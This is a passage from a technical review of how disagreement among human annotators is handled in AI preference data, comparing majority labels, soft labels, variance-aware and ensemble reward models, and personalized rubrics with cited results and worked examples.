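*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines disagreement over where offensive language becomes hate speech. It uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, all three annotators found 405 (42.6%) harmful but disagreed about whether they were hateful or merely offensive.

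Muhumuza and colleagues take this concentration as a sign that people have different thresholds for hate. They also found more disagreement over posts with the majority label "offensive" (67.9%) than over hateful (50.5%) or normal ones (35.5%). That is weaker evidence than it looks, because "offensive" is the middle category and an annotator who is slightly off in either direction will pick a different label.

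They then trained a small language model, BERT, to label posts. When trained on majority labels, it matched the majority on 80% of the agreed test posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Muhumuza and colleagues were more worried about its confidence. When it mislabeled a post on the line between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%. Every vote on those posts was 2 to 1, so at most one annotator in three had chosen the model's label.

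Training on soft labels reduced this misplaced confidence to 65% but did not significantly change accuracy. A version that modelled annotators individually reduced it to 50% but matched the majority slightly less often. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority, so correctly predicting a dissenter's label could not raise a model's score.

HateXplain also had annotators highlight the words that justified their label, so we can test whether careless reading caused their disagreements. If it did, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. But their highlights overlapped about as much as those of people who chose the same label (0.59 for different labels and 0.57 for the same label, where 1 means identical words). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

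This makes misreading less likely to be the main cause, but two people can point to the same slur and still understand "hate speech" differently. Muhumuza and colleagues caution that three annotators per post are too few to distinguish differing thresholds from noise, since any 2-to-1 split could be one person's error. They haven't tested reward models, and offer the extension to them as a hypothesis.

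### When most people accept more than one answer

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of when Malaysia became independent as an illustration, not a finding. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. People may accept both dates, depending on which history they have in mind, but a developer who rewards only the most popular answer will train a chatbot to give just one.

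Chua and colleagues tested the idea with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged three AI-written responses to each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not, rather than picking a winner, and could accept all of them or none. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority approval, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted them. Choosing one winner per prompt would discard 126 of the 232 responses that had majority approval.

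One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the second response loses even though most participants accepted it.

Critics of majority labels usually object that these labels discard the views of people like the fifth annotator. In this study, picking one winner also discarded answers that most people approved of. All five annotators of the ibuprofen pair might have accepted either answer if asked. The label "detailed" would then record only a mild preference, and a criterion extracted from it could lead a judge to mark down short answers that nobody had objected to.

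The 79% figure is weaker evidence of coexisting cultural perspectives than Chua and colleagues suggest. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Chua and colleagues did check whether the participants who accepted the most were indiscriminate, and found that their choices matched the consensus about as well as anyone's. Still, the result mainly shows that people are often happy with several answers, and that a format forcing them to pick one will hide this.

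The sample is also small and was not meant to represent Malaysia. Chua and colleagues selected 44 people to cover a range of ethnic and age groups, but the final data included only 20, with just one person in some categories. They present the study as a demonstration that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is in the country.

### Error, prejudice and what to keep

Some disagreement isn't worth preserving. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels express no preference at all, citing 1960s research in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In their own analysis of AI feedback, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. On this evidence, a developer who keeps every dissenting vote will keep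 a lot of noise.

But the finding is an equally strong objection to majority voting, because the inconsistent annotators had been changing the majority label. There is also good evidence that much disagreement isn't random. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' scores often form clusters or opposite camps, whereas careless mistakes should scatter around an average. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a dataset of judgments on whether one sentence follows from another.

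Researchers who want to keep disagreement still discard some of it. Aroyo and Welty removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with the crowd and rarely agreed with any other worker. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping disagreement shared across a whole group. The method recovered the true labels better than traditional merging did, but the test used synthetic data, in which the researchers knew which labels were noise.

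Both approaches need at least two annotators with the same taste to distinguish dissent from noise. In the health example, none of the other four annotators shares the fifth's taste, so the fifth could easily look like someone clicking at random.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) relies on a riskier assumption, that large departures from consensus are more likely to be errors. Its method therefore gives a minority group's label less weight the more strongly a general reward model disagrees with it. This may well filter out mistakes, but it also gives a minority the least influence where its preferences differ most from everyone else's.

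Prejudice is a harder problem than error because it can be consistent. *PluriHarms* (2026) cites evidence that annotators' beliefs systematically shape what they rate as toxic. Someone who always rates insults against one group as harmless would pass any test of consistency, and a few like-minded annotators would look like a cultural perspective. Saravanan and colleagues are careful not to claim that every persistent disagreement deserves respect.

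However, majority voting does not protect against prejudice, because it removes rare views whether or not they are prejudiced. If most annotators see nothing wrong with an insult, the merged label records their view and drops the objection of the people the insult targets. Muhumuza and colleagues cite Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, who argue that the majority may be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority among the annotators.

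Keeping individual labels also doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Prabhakaran and colleagues ask dataset builders to release these labels, preferably anonymously, and to let each user decide how to combine them. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes two purposes of labelling. A single label per item is appropriate when a developer has already decided that slurs are unacceptable and wants annotators to apply that rule, but it defeats the purpose when the aim is to find out what people think. Developers who extract criteria from preference labels are mostly trying to find out what people want. They may have good reasons to overrule some annotators, but they can't give those reasons without looking at the individual labels.

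## The case for keeping the distribution of labels

A developer who keeps the individual votes still has to decide what to train on. The simplest choice is a soft label, which records the ibuprofen pair as 80% "detailed" and 20% "short". Supporters want the trained model to reproduce the split in votes, not just the majority choice.

### Training against vote shares

A model that predicts labels gives each possible label a probability. In soft-label training, developers minimise the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the vote shares:

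$$H(p,q) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log q_c = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of annotators who chose label $c$, and $q_c$ is the model's probability for it. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how divided the votes are, and training can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes the loss by predicting the vote shares exactly. With a majority label, $p_c$ is 1 for the winner and 0 for every other label, so the model minimizes the loss by giving the winner a probability of 1.

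A Bradley-Terry reward model has only two labels per pair, and its prediction depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the two scores. If $p$ is the share of annotators who chose the first response, the loss and its slope are

$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - p$$

The loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where its slope is zero. For the ibuprofen pair's 80/20 split, that is 1.386. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of training recovers the true rewards if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the data reflect their true distribution.

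Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, no single label is correct, so a model should learn the distribution of their votes. They trained small classifiers on majority labels and on vote shares (soft labels), then compared the predictions with the annotators' full distributions.

| Task | Votes per item | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
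|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photos (from CIFAR-10H) | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (ChaosNLI) | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on all three tasks, with no significant loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues give the average reduction in divergence as 32%, but that figure matches only the photo task. The reductions for the two text tasks work out to 13% and 16%. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak, even with 100 votes per item.

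The argument that the distribution is the correct target is also weaker when there are few votes, because the soft label is then a rough estimate of what the population thinks. If a population splits 80/20 and five people vote, there is only a 41% chance of a 4-to-1 vote, matching the population, and a 33% chance that all five pick the majority's answer.

### Delivering the votes one at a time

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that the form of the labels may matter in these cases. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photos, each labeled by many people. They showed the model one person's vote at a time instead of a vote share, either rotating through the votes or drawing one at random on each pass through the data. The table gives the cross-entropy between the full human distribution and the model's predictions, where lower is better.

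| Training labels | 5 votes per photo | 10 votes | 25 votes | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.510 |
| Single votes in rotation | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Single votes at random | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.505 |

Single votes did better than soft labels when each photo had few votes, but with full distributions the differences were no larger than chance would explain. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that random votes and soft labels have the same loss on average, so the advantage must come from the path training takes. Single votes make training noisier, especially on photos that people disagree about. A plausible explanation is that this noise keeps the model from fitting too closely to a soft label based on five votes, which is a precise target that may be wrong. In line with this, the advantage was larger for photos whose sampled votes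 were further from the full distribution.

The comparisons with few votes provide only weak evidence, because each rests on five training runs, all use the same image dataset, and none is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is much clearer that merging votes into majority labels worsens results. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.728, far worse than either alternative. Developers who store each vote separately can use either alternative.

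### Scores with a spread

A reward gap of zero can mean that everyone finds two answers about equally good, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half the other. A Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish these cases. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that soft labels only shrink the gap between scores. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that training reward models on every annotator's label made the models less confident but no better at identifying contested pairs.

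Fang and colleagues instead predict two numbers for each response, a mean score $r$ and a spread $s$. They treat people's reactions to a response as a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. The probability that A beats B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. But comparisons alone can't determine both numbers. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a model could fit the data equally well with small spreads or large ones.

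Anchors, which are two fixed quality thresholds $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, solve this problem. Labels record whether each response clears each threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of reactions to response A clear the lower threshold and 50% clear the upper one, the only bell curve that fits has mean 1 and spread 1. If the figures for response B are 69% and 50%, its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2. A direct comparison of A and B would split 50/50, but the anchors show that B is more divisive.

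With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, the anchored versions scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Majority labels scored 75.9%, a spread without anchors scored 73.2%, and plain soft labels scored 71.7%. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, two anchored versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% for plain soft labels. With training data from HelpSteer3, the anchored versions scored higher than soft labels on both benchmarks.

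These scores measure how often a model picks the right winner, so they are only indirect evidence that the spread captures human disagreement. The anchor labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, because preference datasets rarely include such ratings from people. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in those labels, which the baselines didn't get. A bell curve also has only one peak, so it describes two opposed groups poorly.

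Knowing the spread doesn't necessarily help a minority either. Fang and colleagues got the best responses, as graded by another reward model, when they ranked candidates by a low percentile of each bell curve instead of the mean. At the 10th percentile, A scores −0.28 and B scores −1.56, so A ranks higher. Ranking this way protects people who would hate B, but it also counts against an answer that a minority loves.

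### From a faithful score to a majority-only chatbot

Even a reward model that captures the 80/20 split perfectly can produce a chatbot that ignores the minority. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point, the reference model. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Xiao and colleagues build on a known solution to this problem:

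$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\pi$ is the trained chatbot's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's. Training multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give the detailed and the short ibuprofen answer, and the reward gap is the correct 1.386. With a penalty weight of 1, the odds become $e^{1.386} = 4$ to 1, which matches the annotators' 80/20 split. With a weight of 0.1, they become $e^{13.86} = 4^{10}$, or about a million to one.

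| Annotators who prefer the detailed answer | Chatbot gives it, weight 1 | Chatbot gives it, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

With no penalty, the preference of even a 51% majority completely displaces the minority's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses this result as "preference collapse". In practice, developers tend to use penalty weights well below 1. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports weights of 0.01 and 0.02 for image generation and editing, though its rewards are on a different scale. *ARMOR* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, includes a weight of 1.0 only as an "excessive" stress test.

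Raising the weight to 1 is not enough if the starting odds are uneven. If the reference model favours the detailed answer by 9 to 1, the trained chatbot will favour it by 36 to 1. Xiao and colleagues found that, before this training, Llama-2-7B often gave almost all the probability to one of two responses, possibly because each added word makes a text less probable.

One proposal replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which in theory makes the chatbot match the reward model's preferences exactly. In its pure form, the method sometimes produced nonsense, including a reply that repeated "thank" over and over. A version that applies the bonus only to responses the reference model finds reasonably likely reduced the mismatch with the reward model, measured as KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B.

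Users may not want a chatbot's answers to match the distribution of preferences exactly. If four users in five want the detailed answer and the chatbot gives it 80% of the time at random, 68% of users get the answer they prefer (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the chatbot always gives the detailed answer, 80% do. Matching the distribution makes sense where variety is valuable in itself, as with story ideas or contested opinions. But a user who prefers short answers would do better with a chatbot that adapts to each user than with one that gives short answers at random 20% of the time.

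### Identical splits, different people

Vote shares also leave out who cast each vote. Suppose four annotators each compare a short answer (S) with a detailed one (D) for each of six questions.

| Annotator | Choices in a group with two camps | Choices in a group without camps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S S S S S S | S D S D S D |
| 2 | S S S S S S | S D D S D S |
| 3 | D D D D D D | D S S D D S |
| 4 | D D D D D D | D S D S S D |

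Every question splits 2 to 2 in both groups, so all twelve soft labels are 0.5 and all twelve reward gaps are zero. But in the group with camps, annotators 1 and 2 hold a coherent view about length and always agree with each other. In the other group, any two annotators agree on exactly two of the six questions, and nobody consistently prefers either length.

This difference affects what a developer should do next. In the group with camps, a chatbot that always gives the detailed answer would disappoint annotators 1 and 2 every time and annotators 3 and 4 never. In the group without camps, it would disappoint everyone half the time. A rule favouring short answers would serve annotators 1 and 2 well in the first group, but it wouldn't suit anyone in particular in the second.

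To find out whether annotators form separate camps, the developer has to link each person's votes across questions, which requires an anonymous identifier for each annotator. Soft labels don't preserve that link, and neither does a file of separate votes without identifiers. Asking each question twice wouldn't help, since annotators might repeat their answers perfectly whether or not they form camps. Ensembles of reward functions can represent separate camps, but vote shares alone don't show whether there are any.

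### Vote shares in written guidance

A list of criteria has no reward gap to adjust, so split votes have to be recorded another way. One option is to mark criteria as contested, for example "prefer shorter answers to health questions (contested, about one annotator in five)". In the health example, the individual votes might have shown that the shorter response also won one vote in five on each of the 26 pairs it lost. That would have been a good reason to mark the length rule as contested instead of dropping it. The mark would change verdicts only if the executor acted on it, perhaps by declaring a tie or asking the user which kind of answer they want.

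Alternatively, the judge could output an estimate of the share of people who would prefer each response. That requires a judge that can predict how people will split.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2. Asking a model what share of annotators it expected to choose each label worked much better than asking for its own verdict ten times and counting the answers. On the most disputed items, the stated share was closer to the human one in 98% of comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse on these items than their ordinary counterparts, often because they reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

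The results for chatbot preferences were poor. The best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23. On the most disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, the best language model missed the human share by 18 percentage points on average. Answering "50%" every time would have missed by at most 17 points, because the minority share on all of those pairs was between a third and a half. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt made the HelpSteer2 predictions worse, which suggests that a few labels may not be enough to convey a split. The models date from around the start of 2025, and newer ones may do better. But increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more than predictions of disagreement.

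Other tests also found that untrained judges are bad at matching the distribution of human judgments. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) reports KL divergences from human judgments typically above 2.0, and finds that training on the distributions reduces them without hurting accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports little success in using the probabilities behind a judge's verdicts to match human votes on MT-Bench pairs, though the approach helped with HelpSteer2 scores.

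*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains judges to output vote shares. One of its methods needs only one vote per pair. The judge outputs a probability $p$ and receives a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 or 0 depending on the vote. If people split 80/20, the average reward is 0.84 for an output of 80% and 0.80 for an output of 100%, so over many pairs the judge does best by reporting the true share.

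With 50,000 votes in total, Li and colleagues got better results from 50,000 pairs with one vote each than from 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. This agrees with the CIFAR-10H results, but the training methods also differed, so the number of pairs may not fully explain the improvement. A judge based on Gemma-2-9B had a typical error (root mean square) of 28 percentage points after training on single votes, compared with 33 for the best prompt without training. Just rescaling the untrained judge's probabilities reduced the error to 29. The votes came from Google's Gemini playing randomly chosen personas, and the only test with human labels used majority votes, so the study doesn't establish that these judges can predict how human votes split.

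Adding more judges doesn't help much either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the vote shares of 32 language models with those of human annotators on three sets of ChaosNLI questions. The panel came as close to the human distribution as 2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 randomly drawn human votes would have. Because the judges tend to make the same errors, extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The questions weren't about chatbot preferences, but on tasks like these a developer can learn as much about how people split from four human votes as from any number of such judges.

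## The case for separate guidance for different groups and people

A judge that could predict the 80/20 split on the ibuprofen question would still have to rank one answer first. Supporters of separate guidance would let the ranking depend on who is asking. The fifth annotator would get criteria that favour short answers and the other four would keep criteria that favour detail, so all five would be satisfied instead of four.

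The best argument for separate guidance starts from a premise held by people who think one short list is enough. If 70 preference pairs are enough for a list, as Xie and colleagues argue, their full dataset has enough for about 66 lists. Computing costs hardly matter, since at the price Databricks reports for MemAlign, a developer could adapt a judge to each of 1,000 users for about $30. Developers who train reward models on millions of pairs can't train one for each group, because few groups could supply so many labels. Anyone who accepts that 70 pairs are enough has little reason to stop at one list, though the evidence for that claim is weak.

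### Predicting annotators one at a time

Researchers modelled individual annotators before anyone wrote lists of criteria for them. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained one language model on everyone's labels and gave each annotator a separate output layer that learned only from the texts that person had labelled. The data came from 18 people labelling hate speech and 82 labelling emotions. On all seven tasks, the majority vote of the predicted labels matched the real majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels did.

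Separate guidance can work partly because majority labels may contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. Different people label different texts, so one panel may find a phrase offensive and another may not. A model trained on the merged labels is then trained on data that marks the same phrase both ways.

That system still ended in a majority vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose votes count by assigning the seats on a jury, for example four of twelve to people over 60. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts how each would label the new text, and reports a typical verdict. When practitioners composed their own juries, they chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifications.

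Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, replaced the developer's choice with the principle that the people a statement targets are usually the best judges of whether it harms them. One model predicts which group a text targets, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate its offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4. The predictions missed the group's average rating by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. Identifying the targeted group is the weaker step, and mistakes there lead the system to predict the ratings of the wrong people. On 100 test examples, the model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least one right group 81% of the time.

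All three systems store what they learn about annotators in model weights, so a developer can predict a person's verdict without knowing the reason for it. Written lists could show the developer why the person reached that verdict.

### Constitutions for two groups and two users

Findeis and colleagues tried this with Inverse Constitutional AI, their method for extracting principles from labels. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people from many backgrounds judged chatbots' answers, often on controversial topics. Nobody had explained an earlier finding that people born in one region (Group A) ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high and people born in another (Group B) ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low.

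The researchers extracted principles from 30 pairs in which Group A had chosen Mistral and 80 in which Group B had rejected Llama. Group A's lists favoured concise answers, while Group B's varied more but often favoured detailed descriptions. A judge reproduced a group's choices better with that group's list than with no principles, but did poorly with the other group's list.

This looks like the ibuprofen disagreement on a larger scale, but the experiment can't establish that the groups differ in this way. Group A chose Mistral in all 30 of its pairs, so a list that merely described Mistral's style would have scored well. Anyone from any region who made the same choices would probably have produced much the same list. The two sets also compared different models, so the lists could fail to transfer even if both groups had identical tastes.

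Findeis and colleagues also wrote three-principle lists for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. One user had supplied 9 labels and the other 12. Again, each list helped with its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other user's. The researchers had picked users with different preferences, and they note that the result would vary for other pairs.

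Neither test held any labels back, because there were so few. With nine labels, a rule that votes at random will match at least seven about 9% of the time, so a pool of 50 useless rules would contain four or five that looked at least 78% accurate. The algorithm keeps whichever candidates match best. The two experiments show that the algorithm can write different lists for different people, but not that either list would predict its owner's next choice.

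### Rules that can only find more harm

Lists in free text are also hard to compare, since a discoverer may describe one preference in different words for different groups. Oesterling and colleagues avoid this with Annotator Policy Models, which describe every annotator in terms of the same fixed concepts. They build one in three steps:

1. Language models compile a vocabulary of concepts relevant to safety, such as "ammunition" or "model changes the subject".
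2. A model marks which concepts occur in each text, without judging whether they are harmful. These marks are the same for all annotators.
3. A simple program learns which concepts, alone or together, lead a particular annotator to label a text unsafe.

The rules can only mark a text unsafe, and a text that triggers no rule counts as safe. Oesterling and colleagues chose this design because it is easier to list what makes a text harmful than everything that makes it harmless. Subtracting one person's rules from another's then shows, in readable form, how the two people differ. In a test with a known answer, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and comparing the resulting rules recovered that difference.

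The method is less reliable at reproducing labels. On two safety datasets, with labels from five language models and the datasets' builders, the rules matched 71% to 91% of held-out labels. They flagged 47% to 88% of the texts labelled unsafe.

Oesterling and colleagues used DICES, in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, to find out what majority voting erases. They fitted one model to the overall majority labels and one to each demographic group's majority labels. Then they took the conversations that a group had found unsafe but the overall majority had found safe, and counted how many the group's unique rules caught. Most groups' unique rules caught some. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot answered warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials considered this change of subject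 unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

The unique rules explained less of the disagreement for Gen Z, women, white annotators and people with a college degree. Each was the largest group in its category, so its rules were close to the majority's.

Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the unique rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that a text counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This protects people who see more harm than the majority but doesn't help those who see less. One DICES conversation included a suggestion of tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated annotators found the conversation unsafe, while those with a high school education or less found it safe. If the majority's rules flag this conversation, the second group's rules can't change the result, because no rule in the system can mark a text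 safe.

People who see less harm may have good reasons. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite several studies in which automated filters overestimated the toxicity of African American English. Fleisig and colleagues cite related research in which annotators were less likely to find such text offensive once they knew its dialect. Writers of that dialect need fewer false alarms, but adding rules can only increase the number. If ten groups each contributed rules that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts, independently of the others, the combined rules would wrongly flag about 18%.

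For some dangers, a developer may accept that drawback. But the proposal doesn't extend to most of what preference labels record. Adding "prefer the shorter answer" to a list that says "prefer the more detailed answer" doesn't make the list more inclusive, because the two rules conflict whenever both apply.

### Ensembles without named groups

Halpern and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several viewpoints without asking who holds them. They train a set of reward functions, called an ensemble, and give each function a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the weighted share of functions that prefer A equals the share of people who do. In symbols,

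$$\hat p(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^{*})^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $r_j$ is one of $k$ reward functions and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The bracketed term is 1 if that function scores A higher and 0 otherwise. The true share of people who prefer A is $p^{*}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error allowed. For the ibuprofen pair, giving a weight of 0.8 to a function that scores detail higher and 0.2 to one that scores brevity higher would produce perfect calibration. The definition only requires each member to pick a winner, so the members could also be judges with different written lists.

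A single Bradley-Terry model can also produce the 80% figure, but it ranks the detailed answer first for everybody. An ensemble contains a function that ranks the short answer first, and a developer can train a separate chatbot on that function. Users could then choose a chatbot, see answers from several, or get one at random in proportion to the ensemble's weights.

Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ reward functions are enough to match a population's preferences with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, however large the population. In a simple version of the argument, we draw $k$ people at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward function. If a share $p^{*}$ of the population prefers the first option in a pair, the average squared gap between the sample's share and $p^{*}$ is $p^{*}(1-p^{*})/k$, at most $1/(4k)$. At least one possible sample must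 do as well as the average. So 25 functions can achieve an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 100 functions can achieve a typical error of 5 points.

No developer knows anyone's complete preferences, though, and vote shares are a poor substitute. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble from vote shares in polynomial time, even for a single prompt with the exact share known for every pair of responses. This doesn't rule out good approximations. Their own method trains reward models one at a time, each on the error left by the previous ones.

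Ensembles of two to four such models outdid any single model in experiments, but the comparison favored the ensembles because it counted only which response the single model ranked first. When preferences on a pair split 80/20, the single model's prediction is treated as 100/0, a squared error of 0.04, even if its predicted probability is 80%.

An ensemble may also contain viewpoints that nobody holds. In the earlier example of two groups of four annotators, the votes in both groups split 2 to 2 on every question, but only one group had camps. An ensemble with one function that always prefers short answers and one that always prefers detail fits both groups perfectly, even though no annotator in the group without camps holds either view.

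Halpern and colleagues would let developers keep out extreme views by pruning functions that disagree with the population much more than the best single function does. But this can also remove a consistent minority view that isn't extreme. If every question split like the ibuprofen pair, the function that prefers detail would disagree with 20% of people and the one that prefers brevity with 80%. A developer who pruned every function with more than three times the lowest disagreement rate would remove the fifth annotator's preference for a quick answer about painkillers.

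### Rubrics for one person

A developer can avoid defining groups by writing criteria for each user. This could help more the further people's wishes differ from what a general judge already rewards. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on criteria taken from individual users' stated needs. Models that knew nothing about the user still chose correctly 70% to 75% of the time, because many people want clear and constructive answers. The paper attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences. That probably overstates their effect, since some errors may be ordinary mistakes that a better general judge would avoid.

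*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that personal criteria predict choices. Its model reads three of a user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want in the present situation, and writes weighted criteria for comparing two responses. The criteria change with the subject. For one user, the model gave weight to creativity in music recommendations and to openness in a discussion of moral responsibility. The table shows how often different judges, all built on Llama 3.1 8B, picked the response the user had preferred.

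| What the judge relies on | Chatbot Arena (131 users) | PRISM (720 users) |
|---|---|---|
| No training and no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Training on everyone's choices, with one score for all users | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Criteria from eight similar users | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| Criteria from the user's own choices | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Sixteen sets of criteria from the user's choices and eight from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

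Personal criteria did better than a single score for everybody, by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. The advantage may be smaller for ordinary users, because the builders of these test sets selected people and questions that suit personalisation. The Chatbot Arena figures also have standard errors of about two points.

The results are discouraging for group guidance. The model found similar users by comparing their inferred preferences, which should work better than sorting people by age or region. But using only similar users' criteria did no better than using one score for everyone on Chatbot Arena, and did clearly worse on PRISM. Adding eight similar users to the user's own criteria helped, but with sixteen, accuracy fell back to 72.6%. In a separate test on part of PRISM, giving OpenAI's o3 a user's demographic details, including age, religion and ethnicity, raised its accuracy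 only from 62.4% to 63.3%.

Accuracy wasn't noticeably lower for users with rare preferences. Zhang, Lin and colleagues sorted PRISM users into clusters, the smallest with 18 test samples and the largest with 930. Average accuracy was 65.2% with clusters weighted equally and 65.3% with samples weighted equally, though individual clusters ranged from 58% to 75%.

Personalizing with too little information about a user can be less accurate than not personalizing at all. With one past choice instead of three, accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8%, compared with 67.2% for the shared reward model. New users would therefore do better with shared guidance at first, but that guidance mostly reflects the majority. This makes little difference to users with common tastes, but someone like the fifth annotator would get the wrong answers until the system had learned enough about them.

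*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no preference labels. It extracts criteria from what a person has already written, such as Amazon reviews or Reddit posts, and keeps only those that the person's earlier texts consistently satisfy. It then trains the model that writes the criteria so that the person's next text scores higher than AI imitations of it. This training is needed because a version rewarded only for criteria that the real text satisfied learned to write criteria that almost any review would satisfy.

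The trained version produced usable criteria for at least 99% of users, compared with 49% to 87% for untrained models. But on Amazon reviews, the better of two trained versions passed 93.1% of users' real texts and 90.5% of the best imitations. Across all three kinds of text, the gap between these two rates ranged from 0.3 to 7.8 points for the trained versions. The gaps may be narrow partly because the imitations were good. A harder problem for a judge of chatbot answers is that people don't necessarily want answers that resemble their own writing. For example, someone who posts long reviews may still want a one-sentence answer to a question about ibuprofen.

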